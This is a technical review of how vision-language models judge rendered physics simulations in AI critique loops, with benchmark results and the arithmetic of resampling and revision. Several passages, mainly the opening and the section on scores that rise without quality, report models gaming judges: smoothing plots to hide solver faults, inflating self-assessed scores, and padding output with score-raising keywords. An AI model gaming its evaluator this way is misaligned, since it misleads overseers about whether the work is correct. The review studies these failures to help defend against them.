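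Ordinary two-dimensional plots have a similar problem. If a grid has more cells than the picture has pixels, the plotting code has to merge cells. Averaging neighbouring cells turns a checkerboard of high and low values into an even colour, which hides one of the easiest faults to see. In a critique loop, the same model writes the solver and the plotting code, so when the judge flags a checkerboard, the model could smooth the picture instead of fixing the solver.

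### Faults that pictures show first

A picture is still the quickest way to find some faults, especially those of position and shape. Suppose a program puts the heater at the wrong end of the copper rod. The average, highest and lowest temperatures and the standard deviation are all correct, but the animation shows the red at the wrong end, and anyone who has read the request will notice.

Summary numbers fail here because they compress the results even more than a picture does. Kim and Pang note that two images can have identical summary statistics and still look obviously different. The unstable rod with the one-second time step conserved its total heat perfectly while it flickered between red and blue. In Gandhi and colleagues' work, agents solved more tasks when the judge received plots than when it received only statistics.

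Averages are particularly poor at revealing a local fault. When Yeh and colleagues put errors into their game scene, the average error across all the objects was tiny because most bricks behaved normally. They had to track the largest error in each quantity to find the point where the simulation broke down. The breakdown was also visible in the scene, since some bricks moved on their own and the human figures flew apart once the errors were too big.

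A numerical check also detects only the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for. Few people would write a test for bricks that start moving before anything hits them, but a viewer will see this happen even without expecting it.

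## How well vision-language models detect wrong physics in video

Researchers can test whether a VLM notices wrong physics by showing it videos they already know to be physically right or wrong. False acceptances and false rejections both matter. If one video in ten is wrong, a VLM that approves every video makes no false rejections and is right 90 percent of the time, even though it misses every wrong video.

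### Two pendulums in one picture

An unlabelled film of one falling ball doesn't reveal the strength of gravity. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by putting two objects in each scene and checking whether their motions are consistent with each other.

One test uses two pendulums. For small swings, a pendulum of length $l$ has the period $T = 2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$, so two pendulums in the same scene must satisfy

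$$ \frac{T_1}{T_2} = \sqrt{\frac{l_1}{l_2}} $$

The ratio of two pendulums' periods depends only on the ratio of their lengths, because the strength of gravity, $g$, cancels. A pendulum four times as long as its neighbour must take twice as long to swing, on the Earth or on the Moon. Doubling the playback speed halves both periods, and zooming in enlarges both lengths by the same factor, so neither changes the ratios.

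Another test uses two blocks of the same material but different mass, which slide down equally steep ramps. If the slope has angle $\theta$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, a block of mass $m$ accelerates at

$$ a = \frac{mg\sin\theta - \mu mg\cos\theta}{m} = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta) $$

The mass cancels, so blocks that start together at the same height must reach the bottom together.

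Thozhiyoor and colleagues used a physics simulator to render clean videos of both correct and incorrect motion, because nobody can film a real pendulum that breaks these rules. AI video generators can show one, but they also tend to make objects melt or vanish, and a judge might react to those flaws instead of the timing. Using a simulator also makes the test similar to a critique loop, where the judge sees rendered output from a simulation.

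The violations in the published examples are clear. A longer pendulum swings faster than a shorter one, and a lighter block stretches its spring further than a heavier one. Four VLMs classified each video as "pass" or "fail". The table shows how often they were right; random guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Test | What a correct video shows | Gemini 3 Flash | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
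| Spring | The heavier block stretches its spring further | 89.5% | 53.5–84.3% |
| Friction | Blocks of different mass arrive together | 84.0% | 46.7–64.2% |
| Projectile | The ball launched from higher up lands farther away | 66.5% | 51.7–54.7% |
| Gravity | Fall time grows with the square root of height | 64.4% | 48.9–58.0% |
| Pendulum | The longer pendulum swings more slowly | 62.6% | 51.9–57.9% |
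| Restitution | Both balls rebound to the same fraction of their drop height | 59.4% | 43.9–58.8% |
| Momentum | The ball released higher up pushes its block farther | 55.6% | 41.1–53.6% |
| Rotational inertia | The solid cylinder beats the hollow one down the ramp | 46.5% | 42.7–51.7% |
| Average | | 66.1% | 50.0–54.5% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.5 percent agreement, well below Gemini 3 Flash, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.0 percent, compared with 54.1 percent for the 4-billion-parameter one. Thozhiyoor and colleagues report only overall agreement, so their figures don't show whether the models accepted too many videos or rejected too many.

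The picture itself was probably not the obstacle. In another part of the study, Thozhiyoor and colleagues followed the objects with tracking software and computed a score from their positions:

$$ S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|} $$

$F_1$ and $F_2$ are two quantities that should be equal, such as the measured and expected ratios of the periods. Suppose one pendulum is four times as long as the other, so the expected ratio is 2. A perfect video scores 1. If the long pendulum instead takes half as long per swing as the short one, the measured ratio is 0.5 and the score is $1 - 1.5/2.5 = 0.4$. Real recordings of pendulums averaged 0.90, so a program that only tracks the bobs could easily tell this wrong video from a real recording.

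### Asking about particular errors

The wording of the question can make a large difference. Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) collected 439 short clips of robots from four video generators for *PhysicsLENS*. Team members rated the physics in each clip from 1 to 4. Ten open-weight VLMs then rated the same clips using eight still frames per clip, the number that Shende and Camburn's system uses.

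The results are given as AUC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen plausible clip above a randomly chosen implausible one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When asked only how physically plausible a clip was, the ten models averaged 0.53.

Milkey and colleagues then asked the models to count specific errors, such as objects that pass through each other, vanish, float without support or move with nothing touching them. The average score rose to 0.63. On the clips with ordinary prompts, the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, improved from 0.55 to 0.75. Two of the ten models did not improve. The new question also helped on videos from an older benchmark, where Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 0.645 to 0.720.

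Shende and Camburn give the example of checking whether the temperature gradient diffuses "as expected", which is closer to the vague question than to the improved one. For the copper rod, a better criterion would be whether any part of the rod becomes hotter than the heater, which should never happen if the rod starts at room temperature. The improved question also included an instruction to ignore how much motion there was, which might have prevented Shende and Camburn's judge from rejecting slow convection as "static".

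Measuring the motion in each clip also helped. Milkey and colleagues computed 38 numbers from it, including how many tracked points disappeared in the middle of the picture, which suggests that an object has vanished. Adding a selection of these numbers to a single VLM's answers raised the average AUC for detecting any violation from 0.58 to 0.72. The measurements alone reached 0.70, so the VLM contributed little to that result.

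A judge that detects a physics violation may not identify its type. Among clips with violations, the average VLM was barely better than chance at telling most types apart, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58. Fluid violations were the exception, with an AUC of 0.82. In a critique loop, a wrong diagnosis can lead the code-writing model to change code that was correct.

The study also tested whether videos matched a property stated in the request but not visible in the first frame. One request described tea as thick as molasses. All four generators showed it pouring like water, and the human raters found the pours plausible. Across all such requests, 34 of the 47 clips that people rated plausible did not show the stated property. The VLMs mostly failed to detect this, with an average AUC of 0.57, even though the question they were given stated the property and the expected behavior. An intent check looks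 for the same kind of failure in simulation code.

These human ratings are a weak standard. Each clip has only one rating, so we don't know how often raters would have disagreed, and one rater gave full marks to a video in which the robot hardly moved. The generators also differed so much in quality that scoring each clip by its generator's average rating reached an AUC of 0.72 on the clips with hidden properties, compared with 0.71 for the full system with ten VLMs and the measurements.

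### The bias towards "plausible"

Some studies report false acceptance and false rejection separately. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired 150 real videos with 150 AI-generated ones that start from the same frame but break the laws of physics. LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source VLM, then had to label each video plausible or implausible. It labeled 90 percent of the impossible videos plausible.

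They then trained the model on examples of both kinds. In one version they also added TRAVL, a component that links the parts of successive frames that show the same moving object. Training sharply reduced false acceptances, but the model began to reject many real videos.

In this test every plausible video is real and every implausible one is generated, so a judge could score well by recognising AI-generated footage. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) prevented this in *PhyDetEx* by including plausible generated videos in their 500-video test set. They also trained their own judge, also named PhyDetEx, on pairs of real and physically impossible videos.

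| Judge | Test | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | TRAVL | 90.0% | 1.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, trained on examples | TRAVL | 16.7% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, trained with TRAVL | TRAVL | 16.0% | 42.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | PhyDetEx | 89.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | PhyDetEx | 46.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | PhyDetEx | 41.6% | 10.0% |
| PhyDetEx | PhyDetEx | 24.4% | 10.8% |

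All eleven general-purpose models in the PhyDetEx test accepted videos with wrong physics far more often than they rejected videos with correct physics. If Qwen3-VL-30B had the same error rates on simulations and judged 50 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, it would accept 45 of the correct programs and 21 of the wrong ones. About a third of the programs it accepted would therefore be wrong.

Wang, Wang and Zhang suggest that the bias arises because VLMs train mostly on real footage, where the physics is always right. They tested this by telling models that the videos were, or might be, AI-generated. For one model, InternVL2.5-26B, the firmest version of this hint cut false acceptances from 35 to 10 percent but raised false rejections from 22 to 48 percent. The average of its accuracies on plausible and implausible videos stayed at about 71 percent, so the hint did not make the model better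 at telling the two apart.

A critique also has to describe the fault correctly. Motamed and colleagues asked models to explain their verdicts and had people check the explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly explained every real video but only 41 percent of the impossible ones. GPT-4o correctly explained 85 percent of the real videos and 33 percent of the impossible ones. The figures for impossible videos understate how often the models noticed a fault, because a model that noticed one but misdescribed it got no credit.

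The bias can also favour rejection. In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen VLMs to rate the plausibility of real and generated videos from 1 to 5. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B gave the top score to a disproportionate share of both real and generated videos, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended towards the lowest score. The same threshold, such as 85 percent, can therefore be lenient with one judge and strict with another.

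A critique loop could choose between two versions of a program by asking a model which version's video is more plausible, without needing a fixed scale. But the best model in PhysVista chose correctly for only 59 percent of pairs. Guessing might score below 50 percent, because some pairs contain two real videos and the right answer is that they are equal. Models tended to pick a winner even in those pairs. They did best when one video was real and the other generated, and considerably worse with two generated videos of similar scenes. Videos from two versions of the same simulation would resemble the harder case.

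### Events are easier to judge than rates

Vision-language models can still agree well with human judges, partly because many benchmarks test for events that anyone can see. Wang and colleagues, for example, report 87.8 percent agreement for their Python animations.

*SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to grade generated videos of experiments. In one experiment, an unpeeled orange should float because its peel holds air, while a peeled one should sink. The VLM doesn't have to know this, because experts have already decided which outcome is correct. It receives 49 frames and answers one question about whether the fruit sinks and another about whether it floats. Even so, Yang and colleagues call its agreement with people imperfect.

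*PAN 2* (2026) presents an AI model that predicts how a scene will change. The paper's VLM judge agreed moderately with three human annotators on single actions and more closely on longer plans, but its individual verdicts were noisy. Noise is a bigger problem in a critique loop, which acts on each verdict separately, than in a benchmark, which averages many verdicts to rank video generators.

Motamed and colleagues point out that many VLMs sample a limited number of frames and encode each one separately, which discards the continuity of the motion. A single frame can show an orange at the bottom of a tank, a light block hanging lower than a heavy one, or one sliding block at the bottom of its ramp while the other is still on its way. But to find a pendulum's period, which no single frame shows, the judge has to locate the bob in many frames and work out the time between turning points.

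This fits Gemini 3 Flash's high scores for springs and friction. It could also explain the low scores for rolling cylinders, because one cylinder leads in both the correct and the incorrect videos, and the judge has to identify the hollow one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84 percent on springs and only 50 percent on friction.

*QuantiPhy* (2025) tests whether VLMs can estimate sizes, speeds and accelerations when given one real measurement. For example, if a billiard ball 5.7 centimetres wide covers 20 pixels and moves 140 pixels in half a second, it has travelled about 40 centimetres at about 80 centimetres per second. The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends on accurate pixel measurements. According to *SceneRuler* (2026), VLMs that answer such questions directly have no explicit way to convert pixels into real units, so their estimates can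 drift. SceneRuler instead has the VLM describe the objects and how they move, and takes the magnitudes from known sizes or a separate fitting step.

A judge's score also depends on where the correct answers come from. When people label the videos, the score doesn't drop if the judge misses an error that people also overlook, such as the distorted collisions that O'Sullivan and colleagues' volunteers often accepted. Principia takes its answers from the simulator, so missing such an error lowers the score. Thozhiyoor and colleagues don't report how well people do on the same videos, and some of the tests may be hard for people too.

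### Newer models and scientific animations

Most of these judges are no longer the best available. PhysVista includes two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, along with their predecessors.

| Task in PhysVista | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating plausibility (rank correlation with the labels) | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Choosing the more plausible of two videos | 51% | 54% | 38% | 57% |
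| Putting shuffled frames in order | 41% | 83% | 52% | 91% |
| Picking the right criticism of a violation | 71% | 88% | 82% | 87% |
| Estimating the size ratio of two objects | 43% | 35% | 25% | 35% |

The newer models are much better at following a sequence of events, and their ratings match the labels more closely. They also usually pick the right criticism when they can choose from a list and the video is known to contain a violation, but a critique loop has no such list and no guarantee of a violation. Estimating ratios remains difficult, and the highest score among the sixteen models was GPT-5.2's 43 percent.

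More powerful models may do better still. *PhySimCode* (2026) tests whether models can watch a video of a physical process and write code that reproduces it. On ten hard examples, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 far outperformed the ten models in the main study. This suggests they extract more information about motion from video, but the test doesn't measure whether they would reject a wrong simulation.

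Better instructions might also help. Principia's pendulum prompt includes the instruction to check "specifically the time period of the swings" but omits the rule that the longer pendulum should be slower. A critique loop could include that rule in its criteria, so Principia may underestimate how well such a judge would perform. The judge would still have to identify correctly which pendulum was slower.

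The largest gap in the evidence is on animations of scientific fields such as temperature, pressure or concentration. A limited search of research papers up to December 2026 found no controlled test of a VLM judge on such animations. In February 2026, Shende and Camburn called the use of VLMs to check simulation code from its rendered frames "largely unexplored". The closest match is *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can work out a formula from still images of two-dimensional fields. All 30 of its scenarios are steady states, which do not change over time.

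Error rates from videos of robots and pendulums may not carry over to animations of simulated fields, such as the temperature along a heated rod. These animations have no moving camera or cluttered background, and a colour bar can supply real units. But VLMs have probably seen far fewer temperature fields than ordinary videos. Many errors in field simulations also affect how fast something happens. For example, a program that uses the conductivity of brass instead of copper still shows heat spreading from the heater, only more slowly.

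*Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) includes 32 Python programs that simulate heat, waves and fluid flow, and a faulty version of each that still runs, with faults such as flipped signs and extra terms. The researchers gave AI models the code instead of pictures, and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether a program was physically valid with 93 percent accuracy before running anything. This result can't be compared directly with the Principia scores, because the model is newer and many of the faults make the simulated values grow without limit. Showing the same model only the rendered output from these programs would measure how much accuracy it loses when it can't see the code.

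## Where repeated critique ends up

A VLM's error rates describe single verdicts. A critique loop strings verdicts together, and each rejection changes the program that the judge sees next.

People may call such a loop converged when the code stops changing, when the judge's score passes the threshold, or when the error against a reference solution falls close to zero. Only the last concerns the physics. Suppose a model writes a program for the copper rod and leaves out surface heat loss. The judge's first critique is that the strip never changes colour, so the model fixes the palette. The second is that the plot needs a colour bar, so the model adds one. The judge's next score is 92 percent, with no further changes suggested. The code and the score have both settled, but the middle of the rod is still five degrees too warm because no revision changed the equation.

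A score can even rise because of how a method selects revisions. *ReLook* (2025), a method for training models to write web pages, keeps a revision only if it raises a visual judge's score, so the score cannot fall even if the page gets worse. Shende and Camburn's loop has the same property because it returns the highest-scoring version it has seen.

### Trying again until the judge accepts

In the simplest loop, the model writes a new program each time without using the critique, and the loop returns the first program the judge accepts. The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any loop of this kind.

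Suppose 20 percent of drafts are right, and the judge accepts 90 percent of right programs and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. So 18 of the 26 accepted programs, or 69 percent, are right. In general, if a share $p$ of drafts is right and the judge accepts right programs at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, Bayes' rule gives

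$$ P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,\tau}{p\,\tau + (1-p)\,f} $$

The number of rounds does not appear in this formula. Every new draft comes from the same mix and faces the same judge, so extra rounds only make it more likely that the judge accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending with a right answer when the loop allows $N$ drafts:

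$$ S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = p\,\tau, \quad s = p\,\tau + (1-p)\,f $$

| Drafts allowed | Ends with a right program | Ends with a wrong program | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 5 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 69% | 31% | 0% |

If the judge accepts half of all wrong programs instead of a tenth, the ceiling drops from 69 to 31 percent. An acceptance rate that high is plausible, since several VLMs accepted more than 40 percent of the videos with wrong physics in PhyDetEx.

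False rejection matters less here. If a judge never accepted a wrong program, rejecting right ones would only make the process slower. But if it accepts some wrong programs, rejecting right ones gives wrong ones more chances to be accepted. If the first judge accepted only half of the right programs, its ceiling would fall from 69 to 56 percent.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this argument on ordinary programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using unit tests (short automatic checks) in place of a judge. They took programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests and ran a much larger set of tests on them. Programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

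They also found that the share of wrong programs grows with the number of attempts. The example above doesn't reproduce this because every request in it is equally hard. Suppose half of the requests are easy, with 38 percent of drafts right, and half are hard, with 2 percent right. The average is still 20 percent, and 69 percent of the programs accepted in the first round are still right. But the loop soon finishes most of the easy requests, so the programs it accepts later are mainly for hard requests, and 84 percent of those are wrong. With unlimited rounds, only 50 percent of the final programs are right.

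Stopping early can therefore be better even if computing is free. In this mixed example, if a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is four attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one. Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits with real models, often below ten attempts.

### Asking the judge more than once

One remedy is to ask the judge for several verdicts and take the majority. How well this works depends on whether the judge repeats the same mistakes. If its errors in the first example are random and independent, a majority of three verdicts accepts 97 percent of right programs and 3 percent of wrong ones, which raises the ceiling from 69 to 90 percent. But if the judge always accepts the same tenth of wrong programs and always rejects the same tenth of right ones, the ceiling stays at 69 percent.

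Iyengar found examples of both patterns in the verdicts of eight language-model judges. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and hardly changed the final success rate. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes were less consistent, and using nine verdicts raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the system could choose from 64 drafts.

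A visual judge's errors are probably closer to the mathematics case. A judge gets the insulated rod wrong because the frames don't show how much heat the surface should lose. Viewing the same frames again, or showing them to another VLM, doesn't add that information.

A new code-writing model can also change the judge's error rate. Iyengar compared wrong solutions from 17 models on one programming benchmark. The standard tests passed 31 percent of the wrong solutions from GPT-4o and 1.5 percent of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. A GPT-4o program that passes is still more likely to be right, because GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to catch. Anyone who upgrades the code-writing model in a critique loop should measure the judge's error rate again.

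### What revision does to errors

A critique loop normally edits the rejected program instead of starting over. Another invented example shows where this can lead. Each program is correct, plausible but wrong, or visibly wrong, and the judge rejects only the visibly wrong ones.

At the start, 20 percent of programs are correct, 20 percent are plausible but wrong, and 60 percent are visibly wrong. Each time the model revises a visibly wrong program, the program has a 30 percent chance of becoming correct and a 20 percent chance of becoming plausible but wrong. Otherwise it stays visibly wrong, and the model revises it again.

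| After round | Judge accepts | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Visibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 70% | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| 2 | 85% | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 51.5% | 41% | 7.5% |
| Many | 100% | 56% | 44% | 0% |

The loop does help, since the share of correct programs rises from 20 to 56 percent. But the share of undetected errors also more than doubles, from 20 to 44 percent, and someone who watched only the judge's verdicts would see a steady climb to 100. If $c$ and $v$ are the starting shares of correct and visibly wrong programs, and $g$ and $h$ are the chances that a revision makes a visibly wrong program correct or merely plausible, the final correct share is

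$$ c + v\,\frac{g}{g+h} = 0.2 + 0.6 \times \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.56 $$

Swapping the two chances, so that a revision is more likely to hide an error than to fix it, lowers the result to 44 percent. The "Judge accepts" column stays the same, so a reader cannot tell from the scores which loop is better.

A swap like this is more likely when one model both writes and judges the code. Suppose the model has learned from textbooks that the temperature along a heated rod falls in a straight line. It might reject a correct program for a rod that loses heat through its surface, because the temperature profile is curved, and then "fix" the program by removing the heat loss. When the same model revises the code, it is unlikely to reject the criticism, because it has learned the same rule.

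A false rejection does more damage when the loop revises the program than when it starts afresh, because further editing can break a correct program. Suppose the judge rejects a tenth of correct programs, and revising one of these has the same chance of each outcome as revising a visibly wrong one. The share of final programs that are correct then falls only from 56 to 54 percent. If the judge rejects half of the correct programs, the share falls to 40 percent.

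A wrong criterion is worse than an occasional chance error. If a criterion such as constant energy in the Gray-Scott reaction is enough to fail every correct program, the loop can only end with a wrong program or no program.

In the example, the loop would reach correct physics if every error that matters were visible in the picture and the judge detected it, so that no program was plausible but wrong, and if the judge never sent correct programs back for revision. Each revision would then need only some chance of success, and enough rounds would produce a correct program. A check that doesn't rely on the picture can catch many of the errors the judge misses. If such a check catches 90 percent of the plausible but wrong programs and sends them back for revision with the same chances as the others, the final share of correct programs rises from 56 to 93 percent.

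Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, have tested a related model on real data. They asked eight language models the same questions again over five rounds, each time showing the model its previous answer. Two probabilities describe the process. $CL$ is the chance that a right answer stays right, and $CS$ is the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Accuracy then approaches

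$$ \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS} $$

With $CL = 0.95$ and $CS = 0.1$, for example, accuracy approaches 67 percent. If the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one ($CL = 1$), accuracy approaches 100 percent. The measured accuracy followed the predicted curves closely, and the final accuracy did not depend on the starting accuracy.

That last result doesn't hold for critique loops. In the three-kinds example, the loop ends at 56 percent even though no correct program is ever lost. The loop stops as soon as the judge accepts a program, even a wrong one, while Yang and colleagues give every wrong answer another chance in every round.

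### When the picture is the product

Visual critique should work best when the picture itself is the goal, because then every error that matters is visible, at least in principle. Web design is one such case. Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* that critique from a VLM led to significantly better pages than a single attempt.

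In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied repeated critique in more detail using TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in code. A model receives the code of a drawing and an instruction to change it, such as removing the teeth from a shark. If the model removes the fins by mistake, a verifier is supposed to notice and explain the problem. The model gets up to five rounds, and the loop ends early only if the verifier gives a perfect score. Eight people rated the 3,907 distinct images that resulted.

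The best verifier reached an F1 score of 0.815 for judging whether the edit had been made. F1 combines the share of accepted edits that were correct with the share of correct edits that were accepted, and a perfect verifier scores 1. With feedback, the weaker of two code-writing models, Qwen3-VL-30B, produced 11 to 20 more perfect edits, depending on the verifier. The stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced only five more. It gained more from accurate verdicts, because a false acceptance ends the loop before the model can correct its mistake.

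A judge can misread the effect of a revision even when it has a target image to compare against. *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that reproduces a screenshot in code. The paper reports that in a manual check of 60 pairs of successive versions, the judge's scores moved in the same direction as human judgement in 47. A critique loop for simulations has no target image, and most of what it needs to get right is not visible in an image.

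### A loop with a hidden answer key

Measuring the third kind of convergence requires a reference that the loop never sees. Kim (2026) used one in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote code for a table shown in a picture. The same model then compared the code with the picture, gave a score and listed errors, and revised the code seven times. Kim then compared all eight versions with the correct table, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1.

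| | Financial tables (476) | Tables from mixed documents (272) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average similarity, first to last version | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Tables that got better | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Tables that got worse | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Tables that lost more than 0.1 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Gain from picking each table's best version with the answer key | +0.019 | +0.026 |
| Gain from picking the version the judge scored highest | −0.014 | +0.006 |

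The revisions produced better versions of many tables, but the judge failed to identify them. It often gave two versions the same score even when one was clearly closer to the answer. For the financial tables, always keeping the first version would have been better than following the judge.

In a separate run, Kim kept the instruction to improve the code but removed the judge's criticism. The code then stayed the same from one round to the next 84 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent with the criticism. The criticism made the code change more often, but the average loss of accuracy was the same in both runs.

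Much of the damage came from unnecessary rewriting. For instance, a judge might complain that a section label should span the full width of the table, and the model would restructure a table that had been correct. In another experiment without criticism, Kim told the model to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it. Severe losses on the financial tables fell from 3.6 to 0.8 percent. A simulation loop could use a similar instruction to keep the model from rewriting the solver in response to a complaint about colors.

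The average loss on the financial tables is less certain than the rest, because it did not recur in later reruns and some of it reflects differences in formatting convention rather than real errors. The outcome also depended on which model wrote the draft. In a smaller test with other models, the one with the weakest first drafts improved by about 0.09, while one with strong first drafts lost about 0.06. Reux and colleagues' weaker model also gained the most from feedback. This makes sense, since a poor draft has more errors to correct and less correct work that a revision could damage.

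### Scores that rise without the quality

Reward hacking happens when a system raises its score by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of doing the task better. It can happen without intent, because a loop that keeps whatever scores well will find such flaws by trial and error.

In an early demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge of college application essays for five rounds of revision, while people graded the same essays with the same instructions. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or dropped.

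The gap was largest when the author and judge had seen the same earlier drafts and comments. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time without that history, gave scores close to the human ones. The problem was also milder with GPT-4. Both models are old, but the remedy is easy enough to use anyway. A critique loop can show the judge the current frames and the criteria without the record of earlier rounds.

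Newer work shows a larger gap between judged and actual correctness when a model trains on the judge's verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that the model itself judged correct. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent. The judge's scores did not inflate in a control run that rewarded answers that were actually correct.

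Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three model families. Requiring all three to approve an answer still let 55 percent of the wrong answers through. Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72 to 1 percent. For the copper rod, a judge could calculate the temperature at which the middle should settle before looking at the animation. That would help only if it could do the calculation and read the temperature from the frames.

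Zhou deliberately made the task difficult by requiring the model to answer without working through the problem. When it could reason step by step, 76 to 88 percent of its answers were right, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to 9 to 13 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be largest on tasks where most attempts fail. All ten models that Wang and colleagues tested failed most of their attempts at animated physics.

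Repeated revision can also go wrong when numerical scores guide it. *SpecBench* (2026) reprints an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues in which AI agents repeatedly revised code to make it faster or better at a task. On one benchmark, 73.8 percent of the optimisations raised the score the agent could see without improving the result under more realistic testing, and on another, 46.8 percent did.

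Tuning the judge on a few examples doesn't make it safe either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 code folders, but agreement was 51.9 percent on the full set of 54 repositories. In the same project, an automatic optimiser began to wrap every explanation in keywords that raised a judge's scores. A neat colour bar and a caption that reads "energy conserved" could similarly raise the score of a simulation program.

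### Training a model on a visual judge's verdicts

The most direct evidence on physics animations comes from SimuScene, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to compare ten language models. Its 7,659 scenarios cover 52 concepts from mechanics, electromagnetism, optics, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Each scenario has 4 to 12 statements that the judge marks true or false. In one scenario, a charged particle spirals up the inside of a dome, and the statements include "Particle's speed visibly decreases as it spirals upwards".

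Wang and colleagues had two people label 2,136 animations and compared the labels with Qwen2.5-VL-72B's verdicts. They also gave the model the code without the video. The error rates below follow from the counts they report.

| What the judge received | Wrong animations accepted | Right animations rejected | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 8% | 20% | 87.8% |
| Code only | 12% | 65% | 69.1% |

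Having the video clearly helped the judge, mostly by preventing false rejections. That isn't surprising, because the statements describe what a viewer should see, and a judge without the video must infer this from the code. The comparison doesn't show that video is better than code for finding a wrong equation.

Of the animations that the video judge accepted, 85 percent were right. This figure depends on the share of all the animations that were right, which was 36 percent. If only 5 percent had been right and the judge had made errors at the same rates, just 35 percent of the accepted animations would have been right. The judge's acceptances are therefore least reliable on the hardest scenarios, where the fewest animations are right.

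Wang and colleagues then used visual judges to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model first imitated programs that had already passed the judge. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote eight programs for each scenario, and a program received a reward only if every statement about its video was marked true. This training made the model more likely to write programs like the rewarded ones.

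| Stage | Produced a playable video | Passed by the judge | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After imitation | 30.0% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 11.1% | 15.8% |

Most of the gain in the second stage came from more programs producing a playable video. Among playable videos, the pass rate barely changed, going from 15 to 14 percent. Results from a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, are better evidence that the training improved the content. On attempts where every version of that model produced a playable video, the pass rate rose from 24 percent after imitation to 44 percent after reinforcement learning.

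The model trained with rewards from the judge that reads only code earned at least as much reward during training as the model trained on video, but its finished animations were worse. The code-reading judge's reward was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the animations, even on a benchmark that tests only appearance.

### How strong is the finding of no reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues took three precautions against reward hacking. A program had to satisfy several statements at once, so fooling the judge on one was not enough. Three VLMs voted on each video during training, and a fourth, not used in training, did the final scoring. They found no evidence of reward hacking, and the human ratings support that finding. If the model had learned to exploit the final judge, that judge should have passed more animations than people did, but it passed fewer at both trained stages.

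The precautions are sensible but don't rule out the judges making the same mistakes. Zhou's panel required a unanimous vote, which is stricter than a majority, and still accepted most of the wrong answers. The final judge also comes from the same Qwen family as one of the three training judges. The human ratings are stronger evidence because people don't share all of a VLM's weaknesses.

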